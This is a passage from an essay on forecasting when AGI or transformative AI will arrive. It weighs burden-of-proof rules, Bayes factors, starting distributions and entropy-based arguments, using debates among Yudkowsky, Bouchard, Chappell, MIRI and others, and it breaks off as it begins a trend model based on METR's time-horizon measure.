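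Yudkowsky suspected that most claims about distant AGI rested on no model at all. At one conference, most of a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named scoring 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test in which a program has to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best result was then between 50% and 60%, and within months a new one reached about 70%. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who knows what will be impossible in ten years should find it easier to say what will be impossible in the next two.

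The standard in that argument is too high. He asked for the *least* impressive thing, so the panel had to find the limit of what would be possible. People can be unsure where a limit is and still be confident about something far beyond it. A swimmer who doesn't know whether she can manage two kilometres or five still knows that she can't cross the Atlantic. However, a forecaster who gives a late date should be able to name some things that AI will not do in the next two years, and one who gives an early date should be able to name some that it will.

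The Wright and Fermi stories also have a selection problem. Yudkowsky picked cases in which the technology arrived soon afterwards, and few people retell the story of an expert who said "decades" and was right. He granted that people had called flight decades away when it really was. The 2013 MIRI essay includes both correct and incorrect predictions of a long wait. In a 1973 survey of experts, the most common answer to when computers would match adult human intelligence was "more than 50 years", which was correct unless the systems of 2023 count. In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert expected his audience to live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but not a proof that a certain number is transcendental. Mathematicians proved the number transcendental a few years later, but nobody has yet proved the Riemann hypothesis.

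A forecaster can learn something from experts saying "decades" only by comparing how often they say it when a technology is near with how often they say it when it is far. Muehlhauser's essay includes one set of answers that allows a rough estimate for the near case. In 1989 David Levy asked participants in the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human world champion, which happened in 1997. Of the 43 answers, 13 were too early, one was right, 28 were too late and one was "never". Twelve of the 43 (28%) said 2010 or later, or never, which means they thought an event eight years away was decades off or impossible.

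Suppose experts say "decades" 95% of the time when the event really is far off. If they say it 28% of the time when the event is near, which is the chess figure, then hearing it gives a Bayes factor of about 0.3 for arrival within ten years and lowers the chance from 12% to 4%. If they say it 80% of the time when the event is near, as Yudkowsky's stories might suggest, the chance falls only to 11%. The right figure for AGI could be closer to 80%, because progress in computer chess was unusually steady. But neither calculation raises the chance of a near date, and if "decades away" is worthless as evidence, the forecaster keeps the starting distribution.

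### The broken trend

Computer chess had improved regularly for two decades before 1989, and Muehlhauser noted that people who simply extended the trend got almost exactly the right year. Examples like this are a reason to put the burden of proof on anyone who expects a trend to stop.

Different trends give different dates. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Ege Erdil (2025) estimated that AI revenue would have to reach about $20 trillion a year to match the wages of all the remote work in the world. If the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its annual rate of revenue had grown by a roughly constant $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries. The share of the American economy that goes to workers has changed so slowly that extending the trend gives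 a century or more.

Later data don't fit the straight line. Fortune, in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026), reported 106% growth over the year to July 2026. That added about $50 billion to the annual rate each quarter, well over twice as much as the straight line predicts. Erdil had already thought the straight line too pessimistic, but he expected growth to slow, as it had for internet companies. Their revenue doubled every year on average from 1990 to 2000, then grew about ten times more slowly after the dotcom boom ended. His median for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years, with around a 30% chance within ten.

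The further ahead forecasters look, the less evidence they need to justify predicting that a trend will break. If a forecaster knows only that a trend has held for ten years, Laplace's rule gives an 85% chance that it will hold for two more years and a 58% chance that it will hold for eight. If it has held for only three years, the chance of eight more is 33%. A person who expects a three-year-old boom to continue at full speed for another eight years therefore needs more evidence than a person who expects it to slow down.

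Muehlhauser pointed out in 2013 that extending a trend can settle the date only if the measure is predictable enough to extend and a particular level of it clearly shows that AI has arrived. Chess ratings met both conditions, because beating the world champion was itself the event being forecast. Nvidia's revenue meets the second condition much less well. One commenter on Erdil's essay objected that revenue measures what companies put into AI, not what they get out. The same commenter thought that nobody should extend a trend without explaining why it is happening, and this applies equally to two centuries of steady economic growth.

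### The cost of being wrong

Other writers place the burden of proof on whoever predicts a distant date, because that person's mistake would be worse. They argue that if transformative AI arrives early and nobody has prepared, the result could be a catastrophe, whereas preparing for AI that arrives late only wastes some effort.

This is a good rule for choosing what to do. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that preparing costs 1 unit, but that it is worth B units if AI arrives in time. Preparing is worthwhile when the probability of arrival is above 1/B. This threshold is 12.5% when B is 8 and 0.1% when B is 1,000. Raising the stakes lowers the threshold without changing the probability, so someone can prepare for AI without believing it will arrive in time, just as a homeowner can buy fire insurance without believing the house will burn down.

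A forecaster who raises the probability of a near date "to be safe" counts the stakes twice. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 1%, and preparing uses 1 unit of resources and yields 50 units of benefit if the near date is right. The expected benefit is 0.5 units, so preparing isn't worthwhile. If the forecaster reports 5% out of caution, the expected benefit becomes 2.5 units and the calculation favors preparing, although neither the evidence nor the stakes have changed. Other practical reasons for focusing on near dates shouldn't raise the probability either. A commenter on Forethought's essay accepted many of its arguments for a broad range of dates, but thought that most people should focus on short timelines because work aimed at them has more leverage. That may be a good reason to work on early scenarios, but it does not make them more likely.

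Preparation can make sense for distant dates too. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers learned that aliens would land in thirty years, people would start planning at once. So a forecaster who wants others to take the risk seriously does not always need to defend an early date.

### The dispute over 1% in five years

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Chappell (2026) tried to make the case for precaution with as few assumptions as possible. He argued that superintelligence is only a matter of time and that nobody can be confident it is more than a decade away, so "reasonable uncertainty" should allow at least a 1% chance within five years. He also argued that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it for long, and concluded that the risk warrants urgent research and precautions. He asked critics to say whether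 they thought the probability was negligible or thought people should ignore it anyway, which separates questions of belief from questions of action.

The commenter fergusq disputed both parts, arguing that superintelligence has a "way less than 1%" chance of arriving in any given decade and that there was little or no evidence to raise that figure. In fergusq's view, progress in present systems does not count as progress toward AGI, because they can't assess their own abilities and efficiently learn what is missing. Luigi Menabrea wrote excitedly that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could carry out "the conceptions of intelligence". Ada Lovelace, who translated his text, warned in her notes of 1843 against exaggerated ideas of the machine's powers, and the first general-purpose digital computer was still a century away. Fergusq added that even a 1% chance within a decade would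 not make AI safety a good use of money, since plenty of people already work on it and nobody can study a technology that does not exist.

Chappell answered that decades are not alike, much as Karnofsky had argued about centuries. He thought superintelligence was much more likely in a decade that follows surprising progress and in which a fair number of experts take it seriously. He also suggested imagining a list of the 100 greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence, and thought it would not be credible to leave the present off it. If each of those periods were equally likely to end in superintelligence, this one would have a 1% chance. But the example leaves out how long a period lasts, and fergusq could reply that the last breakthrough will be much harder than the other 99.

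The starting distributions from Davidson's method indicate what each side has assumed. For the five years from 2026, counting calendar years, Laplace's rule gives a 6.6% chance of AGI, a first-year chance of 1 in 300 gives 1.3%, and 1 in 1,000 gives 0.5%. Superintelligence is a higher bar and deserves a lower figure, but Chappell's 1% still requires little evidence. To get below 1% for the next *ten* years, fergusq needs a first-year chance below about 1 in 920. If "way less than 1%" means 0.1%, the first-year chance is about 1 in 10,000. Someone who held that view in 1956 would have given the new field a 1% chance of success in its first century. That view is possible but hard to reconcile with how often other ambitious research fields have succeeded, and fergusq did not defend it with examples from such fields.

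Another commenter under Chappell's post, David Mathers, supposed a 25% chance of AGI in the next hundred years. An even split would give each decade 2.5%, and a fifth of that would still give the next decade 0.5%. The example shows that a very low number for the next decade requires either a low number for the whole century or a reason to put most of the probability later. It doesn't establish the 1% default, because 0.5% is lower than Chappell's figure and covers twice the time.

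Mathers also thought that fergusq should allow for being wrong about current systems, since other well-informed people disagreed. Bouchard replied that it makes sense to defer to climate scientists, who form an expert community with a shared body of evidence, but not to every group of clever people with an unusual belief. Bouchard added that far more professors believe in Hinduism than in near-term AGI, and that the stakes there are also enormous. Mathers answered that supernatural claims conflict with known physics, whereas near-term AGI does not. That is a reason to give near-term AGI a higher starting probability, but it doesn't establish how much higher.

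In October 2025, Bouchard gave AGI "significantly less than a 0.1% chance" within seven years and claimed to be over 95% confident in that number. Bouchard used a demanding definition, which required AGI to match humans in reliability, creativity, adaptability and how little data it needs to learn. Bouchard argued that benchmarks mostly reward memorization, that AI had done little for productivity, and that the gains from building larger language models were shrinking. Much of this evidence concerned 2025 systems and needs checking against newer ones. A month later, in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) repeated the figure and based it mainly on AI's slow, inefficient learning.

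If language models don't lead to AGI, some other approach will have to, and Bouchard thought a new one was extremely unlikely to go from conception to AGI within seven years. Steven Byrnes, who also doubts that language models will lead to AGI, objected that nobody in 2018 would have believed what they could do by 2025. They had gone from a paper or two to passing advanced exams in almost every subject, so he asked for "wider error bars". Bouchard answered that progress can be rapid and still not be enough. Even if language models do lead to AGI, he said, they have already taken seven years, and people who expect AGI soon were predicting another two to seven.

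The comparison with 2018 makes 0.1% hard to defend, though it doesn't prove that seven years is enough for AGI. Probabilities from different possibilities add up, so the total can't be lower than the contribution of any one of them. If Bouchard is 95% sure of the argument, and AGI by 2032 has an average chance of 10% if the argument is wrong, the total is at least 0.5%. To keep the total below 0.1%, that average chance must be less than 2%.

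### How much evidence each claim needs

Bayes factors measure how strong the evidence in these disputes has to be. The table shows the factor needed to move a forecaster from a starting probability of AGI within ten years to a stated one. "Against" means the evidence must be that many times more likely if AGI does not arrive within ten years than if it does.

| Starting chance within ten years | To claim 1% | To claim 50% | To claim 90% |
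|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (Laplace, counting researcher-years) | 99 against | none | 9 |
| 12% (Laplace, counting years) | 14 against | 7 | 64 |
| 2.6% (1 in 300 in the first year) | 2.7 against | 37 | 332 |
| 0.9% (1 in 1,000 in the first year) | about 1 | 107 | 962 |
| 0.1% (one reading of fergusq) | 10 | 999 | 8,991 |

If the prior probability of AGI within ten years is 12%, a forecaster who claims 1% needs stronger evidence than one who claims 50%. If the prior is 2.6%, the forecaster who claims 50% needs much stronger evidence. The heavier burden of proof therefore depends on the prior, and "extraordinary evidence" can mean a factor of 7 or a factor of 999, depending on the row. Going from 50% to 90% takes a further factor of 9 in every row, so a forecaster who is nearly sure of AGI within ten years always needs much stronger evidence than one who considers it as likely as not.

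Suppose two people agree that the evidence has a Bayes factor of 20 in favor of AGI within ten years. The first starts at 12% and ends at 73%, while the second starts at 0.1% and ends at 2%. Each may accuse the other of ignoring the evidence, although both have used it in the same way. To make progress, they have to discuss why they started at different probabilities, which means discussing reference classes and how to count effort.

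Much of what the rules about burden of proof do is set a starting distribution. Counting centuries or decades produces a very low starting probability. Forbidding confidence in either direction limits the starting distribution to a certain range, and extending a trend puts most of the probability around a particular date. Once two people agree on a starting distribution, they can calculate how much evidence each claim needs and no longer need a rule.

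Some of the disagreement is about what the evidence shows, so no choice of starting distribution can settle it. Mathers doubted that showing a sceptic recent progress in AI would help, because the sceptic had probably seen most of it already and judged it differently. Similarly, fergusq argued that progress in language models has a Bayes factor of about 1, because the same progress would occur whether or not AGI was near.

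The calculation also shows that Karnofsky needed fairly little evidence to justify his 2021 forecast if Davidson's central figures at the time were the right starting point. Going from 8% to 10% by 2036 takes a Bayes factor of 1.3, and going from 20% to two-thirds by 2100 takes 8. In 2022 he made a similar point in an email to the economist Tyler Cowen, who published it on his blog, Marginal Revolution, as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI*. Karnofsky wrote that estimates like Davidson's mainly serve to rebut the idea of a "giant burden of proof", and asked anyone whose probability for this century was far below one-third to say why. Someone who starts from 20% needs stronger evidence to say 5%, which takes a Bayes factor of almost 5 against, than to say one-third, which takes a factor of 2 in favor.

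### A default that has moved

In an April 2025 essay, *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner described how expectations have changed. The claim that human-level AI might arrive before 2050 used to be a bold one that required strong evidence. Before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" argued that it might come within 10 or 20 years, and people with "long timelines" replied that there was no evidence of it coming in the next 30. Forethought now gives Erdil's median of 2045 as an example of a long timeline. Erdil observed that many people in AI treat 1 to 10 years as the default that others have to argue against.

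As an example of the older default, Toner pointed to a 2016 post that used 8,500 words to defend a chance of more than 10% by 2036. Such a high standard can also affect the number a forecaster publishes. In 2016, Karnofsky gave a figure of "at least 10% with moderate robustness" and at least 1% with high robustness. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* cited this as an example of understating probabilities by giving only a lower bound. The 10% bound puts the 10% point of the interval no later than 2036, but it leaves out the median and the upper end.

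Not everyone has adopted the new default. A reader of Toner's essay described a room of computational physicists who laughed when someone asked whether AI could soon replace them. One answered, "not in our lifetimes". But when Benjamin Todd (2025) reviewed five types of expert who study the question, he found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years.

A change in expert opinion is weak grounds for a new starting distribution. Part of the change may be social, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join AI companies and write about timelines. To the extent that experts moved because AI improved, their new dates already reflect that improvement. Suppose a forecaster starts at 12%, gives recent progress a Bayes factor of 7 and arrives at about 50%. A colleague who takes 50% as the new default and applies the same progress again gets about 88% without any new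 evidence. A forecaster who starts from current expert opinion therefore has to leave out the evidence that moved it. One who starts from 12% or 2.6% can use that evidence, but can't count the experts' change of mind as a separate reason.

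## Whether not knowing the date widens the interval in both directions

Once a forecaster has a starting distribution and has weighed the evidence, someone will usually object that nobody really knows when transformative AI will arrive. In Forethought's essay, Ord adds that people *shouldn't* be sure, because there isn't enough evidence to settle the date. A forecaster who agrees still has to decide whether and how this should move each end of the interval.

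One view is that not knowing the date should widen the interval in both directions, because the date could be sooner than the best guess as well as later. Some people think instead that doubt should make the whole forecast later. Others think that a good forecast already includes the forecaster's doubts, so nothing should move without new evidence. A fourth view is that a forecaster who loses confidence should go back toward the starting distribution, whether that means sooner or later. These answers differ widely in the running example, which has a median wait of 8 years and an 80% interval of 2 to 32 years.

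### Moving both ends

Suppose the forecaster decides that they have been too confident, and raises the factor between the median and each end of the interval from 4 to 8 without changing the median. The interval, which ran from 2 to 32 years, now runs from 1 to 64. The chance of arrival within two years rises from 10% to about 20%, and so does the chance of waiting more than 32 years.

This is the right adjustment for one common kind of mistake. The waiting time is roughly the amount of work that remains, divided by the speed of progress. A forecaster could be wrong about either by some factor, and might have no reason to think an overestimate more likely than an underestimate. If the new error is independent of the old ones, its variance adds to theirs on the logarithmic scale:

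σ² = 1.08² + τ²

Here 1.08 is the standard deviation of the logarithm in the running example, and τ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the new error. If the new error has an 80% chance of being smaller than a factor of 4.7 in either direction, the interval widens from 2–32 to 1–64.

In calendar years, the lower end of the interval moves by only one year while the upper end moves by 32, and the mean wait rises from about 14 years to 30. Doubt therefore makes AI seem more distant to someone who plans around the mean, even though it also doubles the risk of AI arriving in the next two years.

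Forecasters sometimes widen their intervals in both directions. In December 2025, two members of the AI Futures Project adjusted the results of the same model because they didn't fully trust it. Daniel Kokotajlo kept his median but widened his interval on both sides, ending with a 9% chance of drastic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. Eli Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90% point from 2062 to 2085, mainly because he suspected undiscovered mistakes and data shortages, which he expected to cause delays.

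Doubt can also widen the interval too far. If the factor grows to 64, the 80% interval runs from about six and a half weeks to 512 years. A forecaster who claims to know almost nothing would then give transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by late November 2026, which nobody should believe without strong evidence. As doubt grows without limit, even the chance of arrival by tomorrow approaches 50%. This happens because the median stays fixed at 8 years. But the forecaster got the median from evidence too, and if that evidence is in doubt, there is no reason to keep it fixed.

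### Humbali's argument for a later date

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) is an imaginary debate about attempts to date AGI by comparing computers with brains or with evolution. Its main target is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100. Yudkowsky expected AGI well before 2050 but declined to name a year. In the debate, a character called Chris Humbali keeps asking him "what if you're wrong?" and concludes that Yudkowsky should move toward the report's dates.

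Humbali's argument uses *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For a waiting time with density f(t), which is the probability per year around time t, the entropy in bits is

H = −∫ f(t) log₂ f(t) dt

Someone who expects AGI before 2050 puts more probability on each of the next few years than Cotra did, so their distribution has lower entropy. Humbali thinks that anyone who might be wrong should move toward higher entropy, and therefore a later median.

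Yudkowsky answered with a distribution whose median is 50,000 years. Someone could reach it by noting that humans have existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI, and guessing, by Gott's argument, that AGI will take about as long again. This distribution has far more entropy than Cotra's. It also implies a 98% or 99% chance of no AGI in the next 1,000 years, and Humbali has to admit he would call anyone who said that overconfident.

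Humbali then says that a median of about 30 years is as uncertain as anyone can reasonably be, because with a later median he would be claiming that AGI probably won't arrive within 30 years, and with an earlier one, that it probably will. But the same reasoning would defend whatever median he started with. If he had started with 10 years, he could have said that a later median amounts to claiming that AGI probably won't arrive within 10.

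What he calls the natural base rate is one particular forecast. Earlier in the dialogue, set in 1988, he tells Yudkowsky to centre his uncertainty on 2010, supposedly the roboticist Hans Moravec's date for human-level AI. Someone in 1988 who expected AGI around 2050 would have had to move their forecast about forty years earlier to follow this advice. Commenters on the dialogue objected that Yudkowsky had misread Moravec, and Kokotajlo pointed to a passage that suggests 2028. Using that date would still have moved the forecast earlier, but by about 22 years.

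The forecast that Humbali defended in 2021 has since lost support. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with predicting the AI boom, but calls a date in the 2050s no longer plausible and puts most current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. She may still be right, since AGI hasn't arrived. But someone who used her dates as the neutral position in 2021 would need a different one now, even though the question "what if you're wrong?" hasn't changed.

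Yudkowsky wanted to answer someone he had met who was puzzled that Yudkowsky's doubts didn't move him toward Open Philanthropy's report. He didn't accuse Open Philanthropy itself of arguing like Humbali.

### Why an even spread gives no single answer

Entropy depends on the scale used for waiting times, so it is a less neutral way of expressing uncertainty than it seems. If every waiting time in the running example doubles, the median becomes 16 years, the interval becomes 4 to 64 years, and the entropy on the scale of years rises by exactly one bit, from about 5.2 to 6.2. Each end of the interval is still a factor of four from the median, so the forecaster is no less sure in relative terms, and the entropy on a logarithmic scale doesn't change.

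When time is measured in years, a very confident forecast can even have more entropy than a less confident one. Suppose someone is sure that AI will arrive between 1,000 and 1,100 years from now and considers every date in that century equally likely. The entropy of this forecast is about 6.6 bits, compared with 5.2 for the running example. On the logarithmic scale, the running example has much more entropy.

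The general formula makes the choice of scale explicit:

H = −∫ f(t) log₂ [f(t)/m(t)] dt

The function m(t) describes what the forecaster counts as an even spread. If m is constant, an even spread gives every year the same probability. If m is proportional to 1/t, it gives waits of 1–10 years the same probability as waits of 10–100 years. When the forecaster has no other information, the distribution with the most entropy is m, rescaled so that its total is 100%. Maximizing entropy therefore returns the forecaster's starting assumption. If the possible waits have no upper limit, a constant m has no maximum-entropy distribution, because the forecaster can always raise the entropy by spreading the probability over more years.

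With additional facts, maximizing entropy can give a definite distribution. If the forecaster knows that the mean wait is 14.4 years, as in the running example, and measures entropy on a scale of years, the result is an *exponential* distribution. It gives AI the same chance of arriving in each year if it hasn't arrived before then. Its median is 10 years and its 80% interval is about 1.5 to 33 years. But a forecaster who knew the mean wait would know a great deal about the date. If the forecaster instead fixes the mean and variance of the logarithm of the wait and measures entropy on the logarithmic scale, the result is the lognormal distribution used in the running example.

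The older rule behind this is the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. It works well for a shuffled deck of cards because swapping the names of any two cards leaves the problem the same. Years aren't interchangeable like this, because reversing their order would put the distant future next to the present and change the question.

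Suppose a forecaster is sure only that the wait will be between 1 and 100 years. They could spread their probability evenly over the years, over the logarithm of the years, or over the average speed of progress. Speed here means the share of the remaining work that researchers complete per year, which must be between 1% and 100%.

| Even spread over | Chance within 10 years | Median wait | 80% interval | Chance within 10 years if the limit is 1,000 years |
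|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 9% | 51 years | 11 to 90 years | 0.9% |
| Logarithm of years | 50% | 10 years | 1.6 to 63 years | 33% |
| Speed of progress | 91% | 2 years | 1.1 to 9.2 years | 90% |

All three forecasters could claim to have assumed nothing, yet their probabilities of transformative AI within ten years range from 9% to 91%. Raising the upper limit to 1,000 years cuts the 9% figure to about 0.9% without any new information about AI.

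The logarithmic spread is arguably the most neutral choice when someone doesn't know whether the wait will last months, years or centuries, because it gives equal weight to ranges with the same ratio, such as 1 to 10 years and 10 to 100 years. However, its total weight over all positive times is infinite, so the forecaster must still choose a lower and an upper limit. People who forecast AI also know more than someone in that position, including the facts that Davidson's method uses.

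### Doubts that the forecast already includes

When Humbali accuses Yudkowsky of never doubting himself, Yudkowsky replies that he already has a credible interval and accepts that he might be wrong in either direction. An interval already expresses doubt, so if a forecaster chose its ends by considering how AI might come earlier or later than expected, reminding them that they could be wrong gives them no new information.

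Yudkowsky made a similar point when the character representing Open Philanthropy remarked that its arguments predictably failed to move him. He replied that if he had expected an argument to change his mind, he would have changed it already. A forecaster who can tell that further thought would move the median from 8 years to 12 should use 12 now.

Without this rule, a critic can keep moving a forecast by repeating the same question. Suppose that each time someone asks "what if you're wrong?", the forecaster moves 20% of the probability to an exponential distribution with a mean of 200 years, or a steady chance of about 0.5% a year. The median goes from 8 years to 11, then 16, then 26, even though the critic has offered no facts about AI. Yudkowsky observed that the question sounds just as forceful after a person has adjusted for it as before.

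The rule applies only if the distribution already includes the doubts. A forecaster who has copied a range from a model, for instance, has included the uncertainty in the model's inputs but perhaps not the chance that the model is wrong. People also overlook possibilities. If a critic points out that a new law could stop the largest training runs, and the forecaster had never considered it, the forecast should change because the forecaster has a new argument, even though nothing has happened in the world. Yudkowsky thought it was sensible to ask routinely about such gaps, but objected to using the question as an argument in itself.

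It helps to ask a forecaster which possibilities the interval already covers. If these include a slowdown, a new method and an error in the main model, a critic who wants a wider interval has to argue that one of them deserves more weight or name a possibility that is missing.

### Going back to the starting distribution

Losing confidence in a piece of evidence has a more definite effect, because the forecaster can remove that evidence from the calculation. Two forecasters might both start from Laplace's rule and its 12% chance of AGI within ten years. One finds evidence with a Bayes factor of 7 in favor and arrives at about 50%. The other finds evidence with a factor of 14 against and arrives at 1%. If each then learns that the evidence was worthless, both return to 12%, which moves the first forecast later and the second earlier.

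A partial loss of confidence moves each of them part of the way back to the starting distribution. If they put a 20% weight on that distribution and an 80% weight on their current view, the person at 1% moves up to about 3%, while the person at 50% moves down to about 42%. Humbali's claim that doubt makes the date later is therefore correct only for people whose current forecast is earlier than the starting distribution.

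The running example gives AI an earlier date than Laplace's rule does. Giving Laplace's rule a 20% weight raises the example's median from 8 years to about 10, widens its interval to 2.2 to 88 years, and lowers the chance of AI arriving within two years from 10% to about 9%. Almost all the extra width is at the late end. But if the forecaster counts researcher-years and expects total effort to keep doubling every decade, Laplace's rule has a median of 10 years instead of 71. Giving that version a 20% weight barely changes the forecast, and the interval becomes 1.9 to 32 years.

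The forecaster can't know which way doubt should move the interval without first settling the starting distribution, which reopens the arguments over reference classes and effort. Rejecting every available estimate doesn't avoid this problem. In a comment on the dialogue, Paul Christiano objected that anyone who says a forecasting method doesn't work should compare it with another one. Yudkowsky's reply to Moravec and Cotra was that nobody should expect to predict AGI's timing well until it is very close. That may be true, but people still have to decide how much to prepare, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that his own behaviour implied a median well before 2050.

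### Working out which end a doubt should move

A forecaster can usually replace general doubt with specific ways the forecast could be wrong, each with a weight and its own distribution of waiting times. The table does this for the running example. The slow alternative is the exponential with a mean of 200 years, which could represent a world where present methods fail and nobody finds a replacement for a long time. The fast alternative is an exponential with a mean of 2 years, which could represent a world where a company has already found the missing method and kept it secret.

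| Change to the running example | Median wait | 80% interval | Chance within 2 years | Chance of more than 32 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 years | 2 to 32 years | 10% | 10% |
| Double the factor on each side | 8 years | 1 to 64 years | 20% | 20% |
| 20% on the slow alternative | 11 years | 2.3 to 145 years | 8% | 25% |
| 20% on the fast alternative | 6 years | 1 to 28 years | 21% | 8% |
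| 15% on each | 8 years | 1.2 to 97 years | 17% | 20% |

If the forecaster adds only the slow alternative, the lower end moves slightly later and the chance of arrival within two years falls to 8%, so the interval widens only at the late end. Adding only the fast alternative does the reverse. Giving both equal weight keeps the median at about 8 years and moves both ends outward. Not knowing the date therefore widens the interval in both directions for a forecaster whose doubts in each direction have roughly equal weight, or who could be wrong by the same factor either way. A forecaster who has only one of these doubts should not widen the other end just for symmetry.

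Many specific doubts do affect only one end of the interval. Trade restrictions, a war or a shortage of training data would mostly delay AI, while AI systems that greatly speed up AI research would bring it closer. MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* quotes an October 2024 forecast by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, that left only the late end open. He said that human-level AI wouldn't arrive in the next year or two, would take several years if not a decade, and could take much longer because things in AI almost always take longer than people expect.

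Known minimum times also limit how far the lower end can move. Suppose the forecaster knows that the necessary system would take at least a year to train and test, and so rules out arrival in the first year under both the original distribution and the one with the doubled factor. Doubling the factor still makes both early and late arrival more likely, but it has a much larger effect on late arrival. The chance of arrival within two years rises from about 7% to 11%, while the chance of waiting more than 32 years rises from about 10% to 22%.

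The weight on each alternative should depend on how plausible it is. In the dialogue, Humbali suggests that AI might have to simulate every neurotransmitter molecule in a brain, and considers this as likely as slow chemical changes inside neurons doing more computing than people thought. Yudkowsky regards the first idea as absurd and the second as something neuroscientists might discover. Either would increase the computing power AI needs and so point to a later date, but it would be a mistake to give them the same weight just because nobody can rule them out.

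A forecaster can also have reasons to think that an estimate is too high or too low. Yudkowsky recalled someone calculating, around 2006, that evolving the human brain took roughly 10⁴³ operations, and concluding that AGI was far away. He thought the figure was far too high as an estimate for AGI because engineers would surely find a method that needed less computation than blind evolution, though he couldn't say which one. He made the same argument against Cotra's estimate. Researchers learn methods that need less computation and seldom forget them, so the computation required by the best known method should fall.

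Open Philanthropy's character replies that the argument depends on the estimate's method working at all. If it might not, the true requirement could be higher, and then nobody can say in advance which way the estimate is wrong. Yudkowsky granted that this had some force. He still thought that biological estimates were very weak evidence about the date, and he had other reasons for thinking Cotra's dates were too late. Rejecting an estimate removes support for its date, but a forecaster needs a further argument to choose an earlier or later one.

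A forecaster's past errors can justify shifting a forecast in one direction. Yudkowsky moved his own dates a little later because he had noticed that events usually take longer than he expects. Humbali's adjustment also goes from doubt about one's judgement to a later date, but Yudkowsky's was based on a record of errors in one direction. If events had usually happened sooner than he expected, the same reasoning would have moved his dates earlier.

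### Whether an unknown date supports a near one

MIRI has often argued against treating uncertainty as a reason to think that AI is far away. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, distinguishes between not knowing when AI will come and knowing that it is a long way off. When the physicist Leo Szilard warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have said when the first bomb would be ready to test, but it was only six years away.

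Not knowing the date widens the interval in both directions. Someone who knows only that nobody knows the date can't rule out two years or two hundred. So "nobody knows" doesn't justify "not for decades", but it doesn't make a near date likely either. MIRI accepts that no observation or theory rules out superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans, in the next year, or a long delay in which language models stop improving and researchers struggle to find something better. Complete solutions can come surprisingly early, as with the Go program AlphaGo, or surprisingly late, as with removing the rare failures of self-driving cars.

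MIRI's own forecast is more definite. MIRI would not be surprised if superintelligence arrived in two or five years, but would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away. Laplace's rule gives only a 22% chance of AGI within twenty years. Raising that to 80%, one reading of "would be surprised", requires a Bayes factor of about 14, and raising it to 90% requires about 32. The factors would be somewhat larger for superintelligence.

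MIRI does give evidence for its forecast. AI can now do tasks that people once cited as proof that it was far off, such as recognizing images, translating and programming. Companies are spending tens of billions of dollars, and tens of thousands of people are looking for new methods. Yudkowsky guessed that AI might need between zero and two more innovations as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. MIRI admits that it has no formal method for turning these observations into a year. People can dispute whether the observations justify a factor of 14, but the argument has to rest on them rather than on ignorance about the date.

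A forecaster who has repeatedly underestimated the speed of AI progress has a good reason to move the lower end of the interval earlier. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049 when asked in 2021, but in 2037 when asked in 2022 and in 2033 when asked in 2023. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI won gold in July 2025.

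But the surprises have not all been in one direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a benchmark on which the best AI system scored lower than forecasters expected. This miss is weak evidence about overall progress, since the models Epoch had tested had together solved 87% of the problems. The Metaculus date has also become steadier. In July 2026 the site's list of AGI questions showed October 2032 for the "first general AI system", only about a year earlier than the 2023 figure. If forecasters have already corrected for the surprises of 2021 to 2023, moving the date earlier again for the same reason would count that evidence twice.

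Ignorance alone can't justify giving AGI a high chance of arriving soon, because people were at least as ignorant in the past. Suppose someone in 1956 had said that nobody knew when AGI would come, given it a 20% chance within two years, and repeated this every two years until now. By those estimates, the chance that all 35 periods would pass without AGI is 0.8³⁵, or about 0.04%. With 10% each time, it is still only 2.5%. A forecaster who gives 20% in 2026 may be right that the situation has changed, but has to explain what changed and how strongly it favors a near date.

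If not knowing the date were enough to justify a 30% chance of arrival in the next five years, it would seem to justify 30% for each of the three five-year periods after that, for an impossible total of 120%. To put more probability on the first period than on the later ones, the forecaster needs either evidence that the first period is special or a starting distribution that favors early dates. The even spread over the logarithm of years favors early dates, and gives a 35% chance of arrival within five years if the limits are 1 and 100 years. The forecaster would have to defend the choice of scale and limits, because the 35% comes from that choice.

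## Getting the width from a trend model

To do better than a starting distribution, a forecaster needs evidence about how fast AI is improving. A *trend model* uses this evidence to estimate dates from three inputs: how capable AI systems are now, how fast they are improving, and how capable they must become. The interval's width comes from the forecaster's uncertainty about each input. Many forecasters use the trend in *time horizon* measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

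### From a measured level to a date

If H₀ is the horizon now, H* is the threshold and d is the time a doubling takes, the wait is

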